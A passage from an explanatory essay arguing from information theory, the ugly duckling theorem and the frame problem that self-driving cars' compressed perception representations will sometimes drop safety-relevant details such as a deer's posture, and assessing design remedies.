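The number of bits a representation keeps also doesn't show whether it has lost something that matters. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three possible states and two signals. One signal carries 0.66 bits about the state and the other carries 0.31, but for a certain decision the signal with fewer bits gives an average payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.375 for the other. Much of the extra information helps to identify a state in which the choice makes no difference. A representation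 can therefore score well on the bottleneck's measure and still be worse for driving.

### Is a deer more like a cow or a mailbox?

In 1969, the physicist Satosi Watanabe published a theorem showing that grouping things without choosing a task still depends on a hidden choice, even when the grouping seems natural, with deer next to cows and far from mailboxes.

A deer, a cow and a mailbox can be grouped into eight possible classes, including the empty one. The deer and the cow are together in two of them, the class of deer and cow and the class of all three. The deer and the mailbox are also together in two. With *n* things, any two share exactly 2<sup>*n*−2</sup> classes, so if every class counts equally as a property, every pair is equally similar. Watanabe called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because by this count the ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each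 other.

One objection is that "being a deer or a mailbox" is not a real property. Blumson (2022), in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, finds that several ways of ruling out such properties fail. One influential list of permitted properties leaves each thing with at most one, so no two different things resemble each other at all. Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) weights them by simplicity instead, giving more weight to classes that a short computer program can generate.

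Preferring simple groupings may rule out some odd ones, but simplicity is unrelated to danger. The deer belongs with the cow if "can move by itself" has a large weight, and with the mailbox if "upright, brown and standing still beside the road" does. A network's weights come from the labels, the loss and the frequencies in its training data, so its groupings reflect the purposes of whoever chose them.

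In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) connects the theorem with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman defined "grue" to apply to green things before a certain time and to blue things afterwards. Every green emerald seen before that time is also grue, so the observations support both descriptions equally. A deer that has stood still for ten seconds likewise fits both "stationary" and "stationary until something frightens it". A driving system can't choose between these from the deer's recent positions alone; it also needs knowledge about animals.

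### Knowing what may matter

Philosophers have discussed a similar difficulty, called the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* distinguishes a technical version from a broader one.

The technical version comes from the logic-based AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes. If a robot's program contains a rule that painting an object changes its colour, the robot can't deduce from it that the object stays where it is. The programmer has to add a separate rule for that. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, this could take almost 100,000 rules, nearly all about things that don't change. Researchers have largely solved this version by having the program assume that things stay the same unless there is evidence to the contrary.

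Similarly, Uber's software treated "other" objects as static by default. A default like this saves a lot of work, but its usefulness depends on how well the software recognises exceptions.

The broader version asks how a robot can determine which facts are relevant. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. If it is making tea, it matters that the robot can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the shelf where the cup stood matters instead. A common programming strategy is to update only what the task directly involves, so the robot records the cup's new position but overlooks a spoon that was in the cup.

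A rule such as "when making tea, ignore the shelf" works only if a robot can recognise which situation it is in. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress, since recognising the situation also requires picking out the relevant features. Jerry Fodor argued that we can't rule out any fact beforehand, because anything could turn out to be relevant.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott replied that people also fail to foresee the consequences of what they do. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection, but Fodor answered that it doesn't explain how to decide what to consider and what to ignore.

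A neural network can learn from examples, without written rules, that a deer's raised head matters, but only if the examples show raised heads followed by leaps. In a modular system, somebody must also have realised beforehand that posture might matter, or the detector won't pass it on.

### The argument, premise by premise

Together these results suggest a general argument that a car's representation will fail sooner or later:

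1. The representation that reaches the planner keeps less than the sensors record.
2. What it keeps depends on a task that people have specified, through labels, losses or examples.
3. If it drops anything that bears on the state of the world, some decision goes worse as a result.
4. Cars will face some of those decisions on the road, and the consequences will be serious.
5. Nobody can list all of those decisions in advance.

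The first premise holds for nearly any practical design, including end-to-end networks, whose later layers are much smaller than a camera image. The third premise is Blackwell's theorem.

The ugly duckling theorem supports the second premise, since there is no neutral grouping. One possible objection comes from research on large networks. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the representations of different networks become more alike as the networks get larger and perform better. Some researchers conclude that capable systems all approach a single, accurate description of the world. If so, the original task would matter less as networks grew and improved, and a large enough network would represent deer whatever its makers intended.

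Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, reject that conclusion. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the part of the world that a kind of animal can sense and use. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, but they don't see red. Bosch and colleagues argue that representations agree where systems have similar senses, needs and limits, and differ systematically elsewhere. They doubt that a bee with more brain capacity and data would end up with human representations. They also predict that even a huge model that contained everything would need some way to select what is relevant at the moment.

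They do accept that some basic features may be common to all animals. Sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal a solid object in the way. This fits the finding that a car can avoid a deer in its lane without recognising it, but it is less reassuring about a deer beside the lane. The convergence of large networks is evidence that broad training preserves more information, but it doesn't show that the planner receives that information.

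The fourth premise is a claim about roads that no theorem proves. Crashes with deer show that it is true of some missing distinctions, but it might be false for a train in a sealed tunnel.

The fifth premise is easy to overstate. Engineers can't list every combination of object, place and behaviour that would call for a different response, but they have known about deer for decades, so deer are a foreseeable hazard.

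The conclusion is therefore probabilistic rather than logically necessary. If a driver only ever faced a fixed set of decisions, a representation sufficient for those decisions would lose nothing that mattered for them. Open roads can demand decisions outside any fixed set, but the remaining gaps, where the representation lacks something the driver needs, may be rare. Suppose a gap causes harm once per 100 million miles. Someone who drives 14,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 7,000 years, while a fleet that covers Waymo's 271 million miles would have a 93% chance of meeting it at least once. The argument is strong as a prediction about fleets but doesn't help much in judging whether a particular car is safe enough.

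### Can better design escape it?

One reply is to define the task by harm instead of by names. A representation sufficient for avoiding harm doesn't need to tell a moose from a deer if both call for the same caution. Grouping such animals can help even when labels are scarce. In the example above, a deer label saves 0.01 and a van label saves 0.03. If three other large animals are as common and as dangerous as deer, a single label for all four saves 0.04, which is more than the van label saves.

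But weighting by harm is not enough, because a calculation that already included harm still favored the van label over the deer label. The method also needs an estimate of harm for each object. Waymo's software gave a utility pole a low damage score even though poles are common and plainly solid. Estimates for objects that nobody has considered are likely to be worse.

A designer could also have the software send the planner a small piece of the original image whenever an object fits no named class well. If one object in 1,000 needs a piece of 10,000 bits, this adds an average of 10 bits per object, about a tenth of the size of a box and label. A catch-all class is a very poor substitute, since it records that an object is there but drops the posture that might show where the object is going.

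The extra channel can't make the best possible decision worse, because a planner can ignore it. But it helps only if the planner has learned to use unfamiliar detail and the software detects that the object is unfamiliar. Anomaly detection often fails when an object resembles a known class. For example, a deer that the detector confidently labels as a mailbox would never enter the channel.

The third reply is that the planner can act cautiously when unsure. How much it loses by doing so depends on what the representation has kept. With the earlier payoffs, suppose that one in every 1,000 roadside objects is a deer and the rest are mailboxes. A planner that can recognise deer slows only for them, and its average loss is 0.001 units per object. A planner that can't recognise them must slow for everything or for nothing. Slowing for everything loses 1 unit per object, which is 100 times the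 average loss of 0.01 units from never slowing.

Caution works much better if the representation keeps even a rough sign of danger. Suppose the software marks 1% of the objects as "possibly alive", and these include all the deer. Slowing only for the marked objects gives an average loss of 0.01 units per object, no worse than never slowing. If the software marked only 0.5% of the objects, still including all the deer, the loss would halve. A cautious planner therefore needs some of the information in the full label, but not all of it.

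Finally, the car or its makers can go back to the original input when the task changes. Uber could rerun the Tempe crash only because the sensor recordings still existed. If Uber had kept only the old software's labels and forecasts, no later program could have recovered what they left out, because computation on a representation cannot restore information about the world that the representation has lost (the data processing inequality).

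Keeping the input takes a lot of storage. At 25 images a second, the camera described above would produce about 140 gigabytes of uncompressed data an hour, so companies have to compress the recordings or choose which to keep. Both methods again depend on someone's judgment of what may matter.

On the road, the car can often examine the deer again, since it is still in front of the camera. The planner could have the perception software analyze one part of the scene more closely, for example to check for a head or legs. But this has to happen within the 1.4 seconds before the car in the opening example must brake, and something has to trigger it. If the first representation shows only a mailbox, the planner will not request a closer analysis.
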